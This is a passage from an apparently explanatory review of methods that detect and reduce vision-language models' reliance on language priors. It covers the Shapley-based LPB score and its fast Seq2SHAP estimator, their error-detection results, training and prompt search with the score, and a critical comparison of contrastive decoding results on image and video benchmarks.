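So an image that supports the expected answer raises the score, though the score was supposed to stay unchanged. According to the supplement, the smooth curve can differ from the intended one by up to ln 2, but the average difference in the data is only 0.009, and the two versions rank answers almost identically.

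When φ_image is near zero, the image term and the error are each about half of φ_image. An average error of 0.009 therefore implies that the image term is also usually around 0.01, unless a few images have very large values. The average LPB of the nine models tested is about −0.16, so most of the score apparently comes from the words. As in the cook example, the words can get much of the credit for the image's effect.

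### A faster way to estimate the values

With 25 players, there are more than 33 million possible groups, far too many to run. The standard shortcut, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of groups and finds the player values that best account for the model's outputs. With 1,500 groups, this took 23 seconds per question.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network, Seq2SHAP, to predict the values directly. Its inputs are the large model's internal numbers from a middle layer and the distance between the full answer and the text-only one. It needs two runs of the large model and takes 0.13 seconds. It is 187 times as fast as KernelSHAP, and its LPB scores correlate at about 0.99 with KernelSHAP's. To train it, the researchers first had to run the large model on 512 groups for each of thousands of questions. The network they report works only for Qwen3-VL-8B.

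### How well the score finds wrong answers

The main test was VLind-Bench-LP, which pairs counterfactual images with statements that a model must call true or false. One statement is that Napoleon's campaigns were confined to Earth, which the accompanying image makes false. Nine open models each answered 842 questions.

When the researchers sorted all 7,578 answers by LPB into ten equal groups, accuracy fell from 96% in the lowest-LPB group to 15% in the highest. Using LPB to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.835, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher LPB than a randomly chosen correct one 83.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

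These results are less impressive than they look, because the benchmark is designed so that the text-only answer is usually wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, a model that departs from its text-only answer is usually right, and LPB measures that departure. Checking whether the model's final answer matches its text-only answer should also detect most errors, without Shapley values, and would be a useful baseline.

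The score does much worse on ordinary photographs. For Qwen3-VL-8B, its AUROC was 0.631 on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, and 0.640 on the yes-or-no questions from VQAv2, a general question set. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected this, since many errors there have other causes.

Scores also aren't comparable across models, as the team warns, though the headline figures pool all nine. Tarsier-7B averaged −0.039 even on its wrong answers, while most of the others averaged above zero on theirs, so a developer would have to choose a separate threshold for each model. Within single models, the rank correlation between LPB and correctness ranged from −0.17 to −0.73, where −1 would be perfect.

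To save computing time, the researchers shrank the images for every model except Tarsier to at most 160 pixels on the longer side. With so little detail, these models may also have relied on expectation more than they normally would.

### When the expected answer is also the visible one

The score's main weakness is that a model can give the expected answer because the visual input supports it. In the cook example, suppose the photograph shows the right hand stirring. One model uses the photograph, and its probability for "right" rises to 99%, while another ignores it and stays at 90%. If we again treat the question and the photograph as one player each, the formula gives the following scores.

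| What the model does | Probability of "right" | Value of the question | Value of the photograph | LPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the left hand and follows it | 10% | −0.51 | −0.88 | −1.04 |
| Sees the right hand and becomes surer | 99% | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.26 |
| Ignores the photograph | 90% | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

The model that used the photograph scores almost as high as the one that didn't. The photograph's own value differs slightly between them, but only because the first model became more confident. A model could also use a photograph that matches the answer it already favored and stay at 90%. Its score would be identical to that of a model that never used the photograph, and a researcher would have to change the hand in the photograph to tell them apart.

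Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues accept that LPB is not very informative when the text-only answer and the correct answer agree. They suggest a second version that measures the pull away from the correct answer instead of the pull towards the text-only one. This would distinguish a player that pulls towards both answers from one that pulls towards the text-only answer and away from the correct one. On a small sample from POPE, the second version detected errors with an AUROC of 0.957. This is unsurprising because the score uses the correct answer, so it can't be computed when that answer is unknown.

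The researchers also propose using LPB to decide when a deployed system should abstain or ask a person to check. On ordinary questions, where the expected answer is usually right, such a system would flag many correct answers. The score seems better suited to their other proposal, finding benchmark questions that don't need the image, because whether the model used the image doesn't matter for that purpose.

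### Training and prompting with the score

Because LPB needs no answer key and changes smoothly, it can be part of a training objective. The researchers trained eight models on 6,000 yes-or-no questions from VQAv2, rewarding correct answers and penalising high LPB. A control group had the same training without the penalty. On VLind-Bench-LP, the penalty raised average accuracy from the control group's 64.5% to 69.0%, and seven of the eight models improved.

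A lower score doesn't guarantee better answers. The average LPB of the eighth model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from −0.031 to −0.518, but its accuracy also fell, by 0.4 points. The test also favours the method, since a model can improve on it just by learning to avoid the expected answer. Testing the trained models on ordinary photographs would show whether they now reject expected answers that are correct.

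The second use leaves the model unchanged. For each question, GPT-5.4 mini proposed short instructions to prepend, and a search kept whichever gave the lowest LPB. GPT-5.4 mini received only the scores of earlier instructions, not the question or the image. One instruction the search found was "State only the details you can directly see in the image". The search corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, or 30.2%. A fixed prefix, "Please answer the following", corrected 1.9%.

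That comparison gives the search a large advantage, since it scored up to 38 instructions per question and the fixed prefix doesn't mention the image. A fixed instruction to rely on the image would have been a fairer control. The search also ran only on questions the model had got wrong, where changing the answer always corrected it. In real use, nobody knows which answers are wrong. If the search also changed more than about a quarter of the roughly 470 correct answers, it would do more harm than good.

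### Contrastive decoding

A rival remedy acts on each word as the model writes it. In contrastive decoding, the model makes two predictions, one from the real input and one from a degraded copy, and favours the words that the real input makes more likely. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced a version for images, with random noise as the degradation. Their illustration is a black banana. As they add noise to the picture, "black" becomes less likely and the model favours "yellow" and "green". The adjusted score of each token t is

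score(t) = (1 + α) × logit(t | v, q, y) − α × logit(t | v′, q, y)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it becomes a probability, v is the real image or video, v′ is the degraded copy, q is the question and y is the answer so far. The strength of the correction is α, which Leng and colleagues set to 1. To keep out nonsense words, they also exclude any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one, judged from the real input.

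If the degraded copy leaves only the expectation, contrastive decoding with α = 1 keeps that expectation and counts the evidence twice, although researchers often describe it as subtracting the prior. In the right-hand example from SOMA, the expectation favours "right" by nine to one and the frames favour "left" by four to one, so the odds are 9/4 for "right". Contrastive decoding squares these odds and divides by nine, which gives 9/16, so the answer becomes "left".

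This helps a model that gives the evidence too little weight. If the model treats the four-to-one evidence as two to one, the correction brings it back to exactly 9/4. But it makes a well-calibrated model give the evidence too much weight. It also has the most trouble correcting the answers that depend most on the prior. It does nothing for a model that ignores the video, because both predictions are then the same, and it can't change an answer if the model rates the alternative less than a tenth as likely as its current answer, because the exclusion rule has already removed that alternative.

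Tests on images raise doubts about whether the method works as intended even outside video. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that it mainly made LLaVA-1.5 say "yes" more often. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on one part of POPE, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, but fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on another, where it already said "yes" too often.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, replaced the correction with random numbers of similar size and got image descriptions that were at least as accurate. They also checked on POPE whether the correction lowers a false "yes" more than a true one. The AUROC was 0.523 for the random-number version, barely above chance, and 0.639 and 0.691 for two other versions. LPB's 0.631 on the same benchmark is within this range,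 although it comes from a different model and covers all answers.

### Results on video

Researchers have degraded video in many ways. *SEASON* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses one copy with noise and another that blends every frame with the average of all frames, which obscures the order of events. Three models' average scores across three hallucination benchmarks rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points. On two general benchmarks, Video-MME and MVBench, they changed by −0.1 to +0.6 points. *VADER* (2026) designs its degraded copy to imitate the answers a language prior would produce for long videos.

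Xiao and Zhou (2026), in *MACD*, hide the objects and frames that a model seems to need most. They report that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on EventHallusion, a test for hallucinated events, from 44% to 61%. In the same study, the older method of adding noise lowered all six models' accuracy on the Perception Test, a broad video benchmark, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy falling from 63% to 34%.

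*Taming Hallucinations* says the gains from such methods on video are often unstable, and an independent comparison supports this. In *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reran three earlier methods alongside their own on four models. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as percentages.

| Degraded copy | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion | Video-MME | MVBench |
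|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal decoding) | 52.0 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 60.4 |
| Fewer frames | 51.6 | 51.3 | 53.9 | 60.6 |
| Reversed video | 44.4 | 52.7 | 46.5 | 54.4 |
| Hidden objects and frames (*MACD*) | 47.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| Altered visual tokens (their own) | 53.3 | 52.3 | 54.6 | 60.7 |

Xiao and Zhou report a 17-point gain on EventHallusion, but the gain here is only 2 points, perhaps partly because this version of the test includes descriptions as well as questions. For all four models, the three earlier methods did better than normal decoding on EventHallusion and worse on VideoHallucer, although both benchmarks test for hallucination. VideoHallucer consists of yes-or-no questions, so a general shift towards one answer, like the one Yin and colleagues found for images, could explain some of this difference.

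Cai and colleagues' own method changes the visual tokens so that the model attends less to them. It had the best score in 12 of 16 comparisons. Attention is weak evidence of what a model relies on, but the researchers included a good control, a random change of the same size. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on EventHallusion, normal decoding scored 40.2%, the random change 41.4% and their method 51.5%, so the choice of degraded copy clearly matters in that test. On Video-MME, the method gained about 7 points for two older models that had scored only 26% and 30%, close to random guessing, but about 1 point or less for the two Qwen models.

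Making a second prediction for every word also takes more computing. Of the methods that *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) compares, the version that uses noise needed the most extra computing.

The most precise comparison would be with a video that differs only in the event the question is about. *CCTVBench* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has such pairs, each with a video of a real traffic accident and a generated version of the scene in which no accident happens. A model must accept a true claim about the accident and reject a false one for the real video, then reject both claims for the generated one. Qwen3-VL-8B got all four answers right for 10.7% of claim pairs with normal decoding, 14.6% with a noisy copy of the video as the contrast, and 18.6% with the matching video as the contrast.

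Contrasting the video with its matching video pushes the model's two answers apart. This gives the model some unfair help, because the true claim needs opposite answers. The method also requires the second video, and someone asking about real traffic footage has only the one the camera recorded.
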